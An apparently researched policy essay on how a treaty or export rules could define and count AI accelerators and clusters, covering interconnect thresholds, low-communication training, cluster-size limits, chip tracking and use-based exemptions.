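In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the transfer rate from 3A090. It wrote in its Federal Register notice that it had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. It said the new thresholds were necessary to cover chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

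In one confusing passage of the notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security told a commenter who wanted a clearer definition of the transfer rate that it was keeping this parameter. But the revised thresholds include no transfer rate. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, the press release issued with the rule, the Bureau said it had removed "interconnect bandwidth", citing public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security.

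In a filing that month, Nvidia (2023) listed the A800 and H800 among the products that now needed a license. The government had planned to give companies 30 days before the controls began, but Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reports that the controls took effect immediately for the A800, the H800 and several other Nvidia chips.

Nvidia's list also included the L40S, a data-center card, and the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Neither has NVLink, so the transfer-rate threshold had kept both out of 3A090 despite their high arithmetic speed. That threshold had been somewhat useful for exempting consumer cards, but it had also let through the H800. After removing the threshold, the Bureau needed another way to treat consumer cards more lightly, so it used the "designed or marketed" clause and a notification procedure for the fastest gaming chips.

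The same thing would happen if a declaration covered only chips with both high performance and fast links. A state that designs its own accelerators could slow the links, or understate their speed, and omit the chips from its inventory. Counting chips that have either high performance or fast links would close this loophole, but it would also make the chips inside network switches declarable, which move far more than 600 GB/s and do no AI calculations. The Bureau's 2022 rule used an either-or test, with a limit of 150 GB/s, for a lower category of chips that faced much lighter controls.

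### Training over slow links

A test of the network between clusters has a different problem, because researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. The best-known is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, in which consumer devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central computer.

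In DiLoCo, each worker is a separate "island" of accelerators with its own full copy of the model. The islands don't average their gradients at every step. Each one trains alone for a set number of steps, H, and then works out how far its parameters have moved:

change = parameters at the last exchange − parameters now

The islands average these changes, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the shared model. This optimizer uses momentum, so each update carries over part of the earlier ones. The islands then start again from the updated model. Because they exchange data once every H steps, total communication falls by a factor of about H.

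For the 70-billion-parameter model, an exchange every 100 steps would have this effect:

| Link from each worker | Transfer time, exchange at every step | Average per step, exchange every 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 Gbit/s | 5.6 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 25 Gbit/s | 90 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 8 Gbit/s (1 GB/s) | 280 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

DiLoCo spends less time per step on communication over a 25 Gbit/s link than ordinary training does over a 400 Gbit/s link. But when the islands communicate, they send the whole model at once, which creates a large burst of traffic. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different steps while training continues. This lowers peak traffic as well as total traffic.

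In April 2026, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues removed the need for the islands to keep pace with one another (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). Each island sends fragments to a central program, which waits briefly and then combines whatever has arrived, so a slow or broken island doesn't hold up the run. Their main experiments used eight islands and 24 fragments, with each fragment exchanged once every 24 steps, and needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training.

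The loss in quality was small. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, scored half a point lower on text and slightly higher on images than it did with ordinary training. Douillard and colleagues also found that models with 2 and 9 billion parameters trained this way matched ordinarily trained ones.

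They then mixed two kinds of TPU in one run. The slowest islands were 18 percent behind the fastest even before the researchers added delays. Text scores held up only when the central program waited briefly for more islands to report. Without that wait, the average text score fell from 55.3 to 51.4, and the average image score fell from 37.0 to 25.7. In another experiment, they added islands partway through training to imitate spare capacity at distant sites, which cut training time by up to 38 percent.

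Other work from 2026 is more cautious about quality. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* notes that DiLoCo can match ordinary training with a fixed amount of compute, but treats less accurate averaging as a trade-off for less communication. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the islands' copies differ slightly instead of requiring them all to match at each exchange. This reduces waiting and makes training more tolerant of network failures, with results that are comparable to DiLoCo's or closely match them. The method is intended partly for slow, consumer-grade connections.

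### How much this weakens a network test

Scher and Thiergart illustrate their warning about pooled hardware with an example in which several sites, each with about 5,000 chips, together carry out a prohibited training run. This would be an odd way to train a model today, but a state hiding from inspectors might prefer it to using one very large data center.

The DiLoCo results make the warning more serious. Ordinary training of the 70-billion-parameter model would need about 560 Gbit/s from each worker to keep up with a step every 4 seconds. With DiLoCo's hundredfold reduction, it would need under 6 Gbit/s, which many companies can lease between cities. A definition that treated sites as separate whenever the link between them was slower than 25 Gbit/s would miss this run.

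It's less clear that the method works at the scale that matters for an agreement. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest run by Douillard and colleagues took about 3 × 10²² operations, less than 1 percent of the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 in the first section. They simulated hardware failures among as many as 2.4 million chips, but used only thousands of real ones. They also tested at most 16 islands, and a secret program spread over small sites might need many more. However, they report that the gap with ordinary training narrows as models grow, and a state that wanted a prohibited model could probably accept a modest loss.

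Each island still needs fast internal links. It has to hold a full copy of the model and the optimizer's working data, which together usually take about 16 bytes per parameter. For 70 billion parameters this is 1.1 terabytes, or the memory of 14 H100s. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 it is nearly 11 terabytes, or about 134 H100s. So DiLoCo allows a large run to use scattered clusters, but not scattered single cards, and a low threshold on cluster size would still cover many of the islands.

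Companies have practical reasons to spread training over several sites. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that operators are running out of power and cooling at individual data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing "scale-across" networks to join sites in different regions. A verifier will therefore see fast links between legitimate data centers more often, and can't assume that a cluster is confined to one building.

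### Limiting the links on purpose

Slow links could still be useful if an agreement imposed them. The 2023 notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on exempting products that contain up to about 256 accelerators and can't exchange more than 1 GB/s with anything outside. The accelerators would identify each other with cryptographic signatures, using keys in tamperproof hardware. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar limit for groups of 128 chips. Inspectors could set it up with small changes to existing equipment and without seeing the operator's code. The external link would carry enough data for a chatbot's text but too little for training gradients.

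A cap of 1 GB/s now looks too high. In ordinary training, a group of 256 H100s would wait 280 seconds to exchange data after every 4 seconds of calculation. With DiLoCo and an exchange every 100 steps, the group would calculate for about 415 seconds between exchanges, so the transfer could finish in the background.

A cap of 10 megabytes per second, roughly what the same number of H800s need for prompts, would be far harder to evade. Sending 280 GB would take almost eight hours, so the groups would have to train separately for nearly 7,000 steps at a time. Compressing the numbers from 16 bits to 4 would reduce this to about 1,700 steps, still far more than the 24 in Google's 2026 experiments.

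A cap this strict suits only some of the machines in a mixed data center. The chatbot company could operate under it, although loading a new 140 GB model would take about four hours, and a group of 128 chips would be too small to hold both of DeepSeek's serving groups. Services that generate video would need a higher limit. The climate simulation would have to stay inside one capped group or lose most of its speed, because scientific machines rely on the same fast networks as training clusters.

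### Counting cards and switches

Network equipment is fairly easy to inspect. A cluster like DeepSeek's, with 2,048 GPUs in 256 servers, has 2,048 fast network cards along with the switches and cables that connect them. An inspector can read the model numbers and count the ports without learning anything about the operator's software.

An operator can add faster networking equipment later. Suppose a company installs 2,048 accelerators with 25 Gbit/s network cards, leaves them out of its declaration because the network is slow, and keeps faster cards in a warehouse. If each card takes 15 minutes to replace, 20 technicians could replace them all in a little over three working days. New switches and cabling would take longer, perhaps several weeks, but that is still short compared with the 90 days between states' inventory updates.

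Chip links are harder to upgrade than network links because the manufacturer builds them into the silicon or disables them before sale. But the H800 shows that slow chip links are a poor reason to leave an accelerator out of the declaration, and slow network links are an even weaker reason.

It makes more sense to record interconnect for accelerators that are already declarable on other grounds, as the draft treaty's register would. Each entry could list the chip's link speed, the number and type of network cards, and the capacity of any connection to other sites. Verifiers could use these details to work out which clusters could train together and which to inspect first. If 2,000 fast network cards then arrived at a hall whose declared servers had slow ones, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

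## How large must a cluster be before it counts?

One H100 would need more than a century to perform the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, so a lone accelerator poses little danger. Several rules therefore add up the capacity of a group of chips and apply only if the total exceeds a threshold.

The table converts five such thresholds to H100-equivalents. The last column shows how long a cluster at each threshold, running at 8-bit precision and half its peak speed, would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most the draft treaty allows in a training run.

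| Rule or proposal | Threshold | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft treaty | more than 253,440 TPP | 16 | 2 years |
| US export rule of November 2026 | more than 12,000,000 TPP | about 758 | 15 days |
| Scher and Thiergart's register of data centers | more than 1 megawatt | roughly 1,000 | 12 days |
| US low-volume export exception (rescinded) | 26,900,000 TPP a year | about 1,700 | 7 days |
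| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations per second | about 101,000 at 16 bits | 3 hours |

The highest threshold is more than 6,000 times the lowest, mostly because the rules had different purposes. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered the very largest training clusters, those with machines in a single data center, links of over 100 Gbit/s and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Companies had to tell the government each such cluster's location and computing power, so this was the closest of the three US rules to a declaration. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

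The order set a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second but did not specify a number format. Reaching it takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, half as many at 8 bits, or about 11,000 B200s at 4 bits.

Other proposals fall in between. Koopmanschap and Barten list two that would require a license above a set speed. *A Narrow Path* starts at 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 100 H100s at 16 bits, and *Keep the Future Human* starts at ten times that.

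### The draft treaty's threshold of 16

The draft treaty's definitions are in *Article II*, which uses the term "covered chip cluster" for a group of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same group if any one of these conditions holds:

- They are physically in the same place.
- The links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They share a network in order to perform workloads together.

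A group's capacity is the sum of its chips' total processing performance (TPP), so 16 chips with a TPP of 15,840 each have a capacity of 253,440. Every chip counts toward the sum, however low its TPP, including chips below 1,600, which export control category 3A090 does not cover.

*Article II* gives examples of covered clusters. Three eight-GPU H100 servers in one building come to 24 H100-equivalents, a group of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips to about 30, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack to more than 160, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 to about 300. Two H100 servers come to exactly 16 and are not covered. With newer chips, a single server can be covered, since one with eight B200s comes to about 18.

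Some of the wording needs fixing. Read literally, "any set of AI chips" would include any 17 H100s in the world, which can't be the intention. "Physically co-located" could refer to a room, a building or a campus, although the three-server example implies a building. The bandwidth condition has no limit on distance. Many universities have 100 Gbit/s lines to national research networks, so a laboratory with one small server might belong to a cluster that spans a continent.

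The drafters derived the figure of 16 largely from the treaty's limits on training. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. The drafters then asked how long 16 H100s would take to reach each limit at 8 bits and 50 percent utilization, which they consider achievable but optimistic:

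16 × 1,980 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

Anyone with 16 undeclared H100s could reach the lower limit in about a week, and the drafters accept this. Reaching the prohibited level would be impractical because it would take five years at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization.

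Newer chips make the margin thinner because they can calculate with shorter numbers. Shorter numbers don't raise a chip's TPP, but the treaty counts every operation in a training run in full, however short the numbers are. B200s can calculate with 4-bit numbers, so a group of them worth 16 H100-equivalents would perform 10²⁴ operations in one year instead of two, if its owner could train well in that format.

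The drafters also wanted to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that many. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book that the treaty accompanies, describes a limit of eight as clearly safe. A footnote to *Article II* says that 16 is twice that limit and is likely to stay safe for some time.

### Is 16 needlessly low?

DeepSeek used 2,048 GPUs to train DeepSeek-V3, and Baker and colleagues consider only activity on the scale of thousands of high-end chips. A threshold of 16 seems to burden many people who could never build a dangerous model, such as a university department or a small start-up with three GPU servers. A threshold of 1,000 would spare nearly all of them and give inspectors far fewer sites to check.

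The treaty's drafters, Scher and colleagues, reply that if clusters of 1,000 H100s went undeclared, each could reach the training limit in 12 days, and the prohibition would have very little effect. They add that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and that models trained with a given amount of computation become more capable every year, so they prefer to err on the low side. They would even consider a threshold of 8, but chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are even harder to find. They would let the treaty's international body change the figure later.

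This reply is convincing for anyone who accepts the limit of 10²⁴, because the cluster threshold follows from it:

cluster threshold = prohibited operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds of training to rule out)

With the drafters' margin of two years, a limit of 10²⁵ operations gives a threshold of 160 H100s, and a limit of 10²⁷ gives 16,000. That margin is not especially strict. *Keep the Future Human* would prohibit only training runs above 10²⁷ operations, but it would license clusters from about 1,000 H100s, which would need 32 years to reach that limit. (It would also license training runs from 10²⁵ operations, which may explain the choice of 1,000.) A negotiator who finds the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s too low probably disagrees with the treaty about which models to prohibit.

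### Linked data centers and foreign customers

The US rule of November 2026 counts the capacity that a data center supplies to certain customers. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing capacity was not an export. In a third country, a Chinese company could therefore rent chips that it could not have bought.

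The new rule requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data center that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems but otherwise applies to all types of work.

Suppose a data center in Malaysia has 100,000 H100s. It is below the threshold if it rents 700 of them to Chinese companies and above it if it rents them 800, and the other 99,200 don't count. Five GB200 NVL72 racks exceed the threshold, so it is lower than it may sound to a cloud company.

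A company with several sites can't avoid the rule by keeping each one small. Morrison Foerster says the 12,000,000 TPP may be at one data center or spread across "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". The firm advises operators to work out whether their sites might count together, and to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

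A declaration could borrow the idea of linked sites, but it would need a different test for them. Cloud companies share resources, balance workloads and replicate data across sites to keep a service running when one site fails. Several sites could train a model together over slow connections without balancing any workloads, and their owner could argue that they were not linked. The draft treaty's third condition, a network for performing workloads together, is closer to what a verifier needs to know.

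The rule's treatment of later changes would also work well for declarations. A data center that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold needs a license, even if it bought its chips long before for something else. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies to whoever now has the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale. A declaration should likewise bind the present holder, because chips change hands and the first buyer may no longer exist.

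The export rule counts only some customers, which would not work for a declaration because all the chips in a building can train a prohibited model, whoever is renting them. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows, whereas an operator filling in an inventory can count the chips.

The threshold is also generous by the draft treaty's standards, because TPP measures speed and the rule doesn't limit how long a customer can keep the machines. A customer with 757 H100s, just under the line, could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in a year at 8 bits and 50 percent utilization, almost six times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. The rule may still serve its purpose of stopping Chinese companies from renting capacity on the scale of the leading American developers, but a declaration with the same threshold would miss a lot of training that the draft treaty prohibits.

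### Registering buildings by power

Scher and Thiergart suggest a register of every data center above 1 megawatt, which wouldn't require anyone to define an AI chip first. An inspector can read an electrical transformer's capacity from its label, and utilities already know which customers have large connections.

Koopmanschap and Barten equate 1 megawatt with about 1,000 H100-equivalents. They find no published count of data centers at that size, but the estimates for larger and smaller sites put the number between 1,325 and 30,000 worldwide. Most of these buildings would have few accelerators or none, so the register would work best as a first step. Each owner would state whether their building has accelerators, and only owners whose buildings have them would need to list them.

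A power threshold should be based on the building's electrical capacity, because an operator can keep consumption low until the inspectors have gone. That capacity should include on-site generators. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that an operator that generates its own electricity won't show up in the utility's records.

Chips also get more efficient, so a fixed number of megawatts covers more and more computation. Together, eight GB200 NVL72 racks draw a little under 1 megawatt and provide about 1,300 H100-equivalents. A threshold in TPP doesn't have this weakness.

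### Which chips to add together

Any threshold on total capacity gives an operator a reason to split its chips into groups that each stay just below it. The number of groups depends on the threshold:

groups needed = size of the fleet ÷ threshold

To keep 100,000 H100s off the register, a state would have to split them into 6,250 groups if the threshold were 16, or 100 groups if it were 1,000. Under the executive order, it could have kept them all in one building. This is a strong argument for a low threshold, since every extra site needs electricity, staff and a cover story.

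How easily an operator can split a cluster to avoid declaring it depends on what counts as a group. If the rule counts by rack, splitting is very easy. An operator with 1,600 H100s could put two servers in each of 100 racks, in the same hall and on the same network, and declare none of them. Counting by hall is only slightly better, because interior walls are cheap to build and network cables can pass through them.

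Counting by building forces the operator to find 100 buildings, which is hard. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that a facility for 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-meter container, and an operator could park a row of containers behind one fence and call each a building. The definition should therefore treat everything on a site, or within some fixed distance, as one place. A building rule also groups unrelated chips. If three companies each rent space for one H100 server in the same data center, the building holds a covered cluster that none of them owns. The landlord would have to make the declaration and would need the right to ask its tenants what they have installed.

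The rescinded export exception set its limit per owner. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced and formally withdrew in November 2026. *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let a foreign buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP of advanced chips in a calendar year without a license. The limit applied to the "ultimate parent entity" that owned the chips and covered shipments from every exporter, so a company could not get more by ordering through several subsidiaries or suppliers.

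This closes the easiest route, but shell companies with no visible common parent would still get through. Counting by ultimate parent is also awkward for state-owned firms, which on a strict reading might all have the same parent. The exception also let an owner based in certain partner countries count chips toward the limit of another company that would operate them. That suits cloud arrangements, but it means the owner's total no longer covers everything it owns. And because the limit was annual, a buyer could have built up about 8,500 H100-equivalents in five years. An inventory has to count everything an owner holds, including chips bought in earlier years.

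Counting by network joins the chips that can most easily work together, wherever they are. The operator's answer is to use slower links, and low-communication training makes that much less costly than it used to be. Sixteen H100s can just hold a separate copy of a 70-billion-parameter model in training. Nine sites of 16, training together at 50 percent utilization, would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 81 days. (The calculation ignores any loss from the slow links.)

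Under the draft treaty, those nine sites would be a covered cluster because they perform a workload together. This would be hard to detect because each site looks exempt by itself, and a verifier would have no reason to look at them until it had discovered the joint workload.

It would be sensible to use several units at once, as the draft treaty partly does, and count chips together if they share a site, a fast network, a workload or an ultimate owner. The draft treaty leaves out ownership. Adding it would make the nine sites declarable from company records alone, unless the owner had set up nine unconnected companies. The burden would fall mainly on large firms with a few accelerators in each of many offices, and these firms generally have a list of their equipment already. A count per office would probably be enough for those machines.

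Because the units overlap, a landlord, an owner and a cloud operator may all report the same chip. Serial numbers prevent double counting, and the verifier can ask about any chip that appears in only one of the reports.

### Loose chips

Someone could also assemble a cluster from chips that belong to no declared group. The drafters would have states make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and to notice when new clusters form. They considered but rejected registering every such chip. They expect few loose chips to remain once states have catalogued the clusters, and they count on whistleblowers to report new clusters.

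The first reason looks optimistic. Epoch AI did not trace about 4.5 million frontier AI chips to a particular company, including 1.1 million that it could follow only as far as China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. A million H100s would make 62,500 clusters of 16.

Trade data point the same way. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that factories have consistently shipped far more GPUs than turn up in data centers outside China, and that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about a kilowatt each, that would be some 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The three write for SemiAnalysis, which sells this kind of data, and much of the data is private.

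Nanos and colleagues' public evidence is that China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so the gap includes servers that travelled legally through a third country, as well as ordinary servers without accelerators. Nanos and colleagues infer from the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 that many are AI servers. This is reasonable evidence that a verifier couldn't rely on export records alone, but it doesn't show that the chips would be missing from a declaration, since China could list them itself.

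If the sales rule applies only to sales above one H100-equivalent, a buyer could also avoid it by buying H100s one at a time. It would be safer for the manufacturer to register every chip above a set TPP by serial number and for each seller to report the buyer. An owner with one or two chips would then have nothing to file, but the verifier could still see that one address had received 30.

Tracking new chips is feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier accelerators need and that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, so an agreement could follow each chip from the factory however low its cluster threshold was. Chips already sold are harder to track because states would have to reconstruct their whereabouts from sales records and what owners tell them.

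### Clusters too small to find

A verifier would like to check a declaration against its own observations. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much worse below that size.

Cooling equipment explains most of this. A 10-megawatt facility needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building that may cover only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A 1-megawatt data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A 0.1-megawatt one needs only ordinary air conditioners, of a kind found on 43 percent of US commercial buildings.

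The figure of 10 megawatts comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four misses are little evidence, and add that intelligence agencies may do better than open research. They also assume that nobody is hiding data centers. If a state does, they can't rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

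Epoch AI's search of large sites used open sources and located about 15 percent of frontier AI chips. A more thorough search would find more, but the remaining chips are probably harder to find on average.

The draft treaty's threshold is therefore about 600 times lower than the size that satellites can reliably detect. The drafters expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

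One option is to raise the threshold to 10,000, so that states promise only what others can check. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did something similar when it left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect. But a state could then legally run any number of sites with 9,000 H100s each, even if inspectors found them. Each site could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 31 hours.

With a low threshold, the same discovery proves that the declaration was false. That gives the operator's staff something definite to report, and gives a national government the authority to demand records from chip distributors and question the technicians who build data centers. A verifier would have to check small sites mainly through these sources, comparing the declared total with production and sales. It could say with some confidence that a country had declared 95 percent of its chips, but not where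 the other 5 percent were.

How much the unexplained accelerators matter depends on how many there are. If 50,000 H100-equivalents are missing, they could be in thousands of harmless small offices or in one hidden training cluster, and the verifier can't tell which from the inventory alone. If 500 are missing, even all of them together would need more than three weeks to reach the prohibited level. A verifier should therefore limit the total that may go unexplained in each country, in addition to setting a threshold for each cluster.

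The drafters also suggest introducing the threshold in stages. States might declare and consolidate sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones after that. This would match the order in which others can check the sites, but it would also give a state more time to move chips from large sites to small ones. Requiring every owner to report its total chip count on the first day, and the chips' locations later, would make that harder.

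## Can a rule count accelerators by what they are used for?

Rules based on chip performance, interconnect or cluster size count accelerators regardless of the work they do. With a threshold of 16 H100s, accelerators that run a university's climate simulations go in the inventory just as those that run a chatbot do, although AI agreements aren't meant to supervise climate research. A rule based on use would exclude the university's accelerators.

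A use criterion would directly target the training runs the parties want to prevent, while the other criteria count hardware that might one day take part in one. It would also spare many operators the duties that come with listing, such as asking permission to move a chip. Baker and colleagues make a related argument about US export controls, which block harmless uses of high-end chips in more than a dozen countries along with the military uses that worry the US government. If governments could verify how buyers use exported chips, they could replace country-wide bans with narrower rules, and American companies would sell more.

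An operator that wants to stay off the list has to show what its machines are doing, which is usually more sensitive than how many it has. What it shows is valid only while it keeps doing the same work.

### How quickly can a chip change jobs?

An accelerator that is idle or doing harmless work could be switched to training. How much this matters depends on how long the switch takes, which is mainly the time needed to set up software, storage, networking and power.

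Software is usually quick to change, because data centers start and stop jobs automatically all day. An operator with a finished training program can halt a chatbot or a simulation and begin training in minutes. Writing and debugging the program may take months, but a team can do that beforehand on a few servers elsewhere.

Storage is rarely a problem for text. Suppose the operator wants to train a model with 70 billion parameters up to the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. At six operations per parameter per token, it needs this many tokens:

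10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 70 billion) ≈ 2.4 trillion

At four bytes per token, that is just under 10 terabytes, though video would take up far more space. A 25 Gbit/s link can transfer 10 terabytes within an hour, and Nvidia's own eight-GPU H100 server comes with about 30 terabytes of flash storage.

Networking takes longer if the operator has to install it: days for new cards, and perhaps several weeks for switches and cables.

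Power can take the longest to secure. An eight-GPU H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, more than many older data halls supply to an entire rack. An operator who has the chips but not the electricity may wait months for generators or years for a grid connection. If the servers already run at full load on another job, power and cooling are no obstacle.

The times below are rough, and assume that the operator has prepared its software and data in advance.

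| State of the hardware | What sets the pace | Conversion time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU servers with fast networks, running a chatbot, a recommender or a simulation | Loading software and data | Minutes to an hour or so |
| The same servers, switched off but still wired | Restarting and testing | Hours to a few days |
| GPU servers with slow networks | Cards, switches and cables | Days to weeks |
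| Accelerators in boxes, with wired racks free | Installation | Weeks |
| Accelerators in boxes, with no racks free | Power and cooling | Months to years |

The first row contains most of the hardware that worries negotiators. At 8 bits and 50 percent utilization, 10²⁴ operations take about 281,000 H100-hours, so a hall with 10,000 H100s could finish a prohibited run in 28 hours. If the hall served customers by day and trained for eight hours a night, the run would take four nights.

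An exemption based on use is therefore safe only if

conversion time + time to complete a prohibited run > time to notice the change + time to respond

The left side is little more than a day for the hall of 10,000 H100s, so a register that states update every 90 days is too slow. For boxed chips with nowhere to plug them in, it is at least several months, so counting and sealing them may be enough.

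### The recommender exemption

The US rule of November 2026 on supplying computing power to Chinese companies depends on what the computing power is used for. In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as "those used by online retailers and social media companies", because these functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as the uses it wants to prevent. Those uses include training and running models that could help a military develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyber-espionage or spread disinformation.

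This distinction is sensible for functions, since a system that recommends shoes can't design a weapon. It fits social media feeds less well, because they decide which posts people see and the Bureau's own list includes disinformation. The distinction is much weaker for hardware, because the largest platforms train and run their recommenders on the same data-center GPUs as language models.

Recommendation software is also becoming harder to tell apart from general-purpose AI. The classic method, collaborative filtering, learns from ratings or clicks that people who liked one item tend to like another, and it can't do anything else. *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, by Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues, compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, on six datasets of purchases and book reviews from Amazon and Goodreads. The researchers gave GPT-5 descriptions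 of the items and a user's past reviews, without training it for the task. Collaborative filtering needed roughly a million recorded interactions to match GPT-5's recommendations, though the number ranged from 300,000 on one Goodreads dataset to 10 million on one from Amazon. Combining the interactions with the text worked better than any single model, which gives a retailer a commercial reason to run both kinds of model.

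Specialized recommendation models still have a speed advantage. Xia (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking*, tested several models on ordering a list of candidate products for a particular user. The models included versions of Qwen, a family of language models from Alibaba, and Jev, a commercial model built for choosing among set options. Jev ranked products well, and its response time grew much more slowly with list length than that of the Qwen models that score one product at a time. But the models built only for recommendation were far faster than Jev. A large platform will probably keep such models for most of its traffic and use language models on short lists.

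The exemption is hard to apply when the recommender is a language model with a particular prompt. A server that is ranking novels can be writing computer code a second later, so its conversion time is effectively zero. The exemption is also unclear for training, because a company that adapts a large language model to its shopping data could truthfully describe this as work on its recommender, even though the resulting model can do many other things.

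A declaration that borrowed the exemption would need a narrower test. It could exempt only systems whose outputs are item numbers from a fixed catalogue, and cap the computation used to train them. The draft treaty has no such exemption. *Article II* counts any process that optimizes an AI's parameters as a training run, so a retailer's recommender would face the same limits as a chatbot.

### When the use changes

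The American rule also covers chips that a data center already has, so those chips can become subject to it if their use changes. Suppose a data center in Japan uses 10,000 H100s to rank products for a Chinese retailer. The exemption should free the data center from this license requirement, but it would presumably need a license once the retailer began training a general language model on the same chips.

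Whoever holds the chips must then apply, but may not know that a tenant has switched to a different workload. The Bureau requires data centers to investigate their customers, and its summary emphasizes ownership and control. Checking ownership makes sense for a rule about Chinese companies, but it wouldn't reveal that a customer has changed its software.

Data centers that were already supplying such customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, 2026, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about the legal status of those earlier deployments "contestable". A treaty could avoid that dispute by giving existing operators a deadline to declare their hardware and not penalizing anything that happened before it.

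The principle that a new use creates a new duty would carry over well, but an operator should have to report the change before making it, rather than apply for a license afterward. If a prohibited run takes 28 hours, an application after the change is too late. Reporting in advance requires the chips to be in the register already, so registration can't depend on how they are used.

### Defining a chip by its purpose

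A rule can define accelerators by purpose without tracking every job if it uses the purpose they were designed for. The draft treaty does this by covering "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations", with GPUs, TPUs and neural processors as examples. It excludes chips made with manufacturing processes older than 28 nanometers. A chip's design doesn't change after it leaves the factory, so the chip stays in the category whether it is training a model or sitting unused.

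Three rules that depend on purpose look at three different people's purposes:

| Wording | Whose purpose | Evidence a verifier would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Designed primarily for AI computations" (draft treaty) | The designer's | Design documents, or the chip's features |
| "Designed or marketed for use in datacenters" (US control list) | The designer's or seller's | Datasheets and advertising |
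| "Commercial recommender systems" (US rule of November 2026) | The operator's | The jobs that are running |

A designer's purpose is hard to establish. Nvidia gave the H100 fast 64-bit arithmetic for scientists and fast 8-bit arithmetic for AI. It designs its gaming GPUs primarily for games, yet the draft treaty names GPUs without qualification. A state-owned manufacturer could describe its next accelerator as a simulation processor, and a verifier would have to argue about what its engineers intended.

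The draft treaty's allowance for repurposed hardware would avoid that argument, but the test would then depend mainly on what the chip can do rather than what its designer intended. The annex that will contain the full definition would be clearer if it dropped "primarily" and set a performance threshold. The 28-nanometer limit could stay, since a laboratory can determine a chip's manufacturing process by examining a sample.

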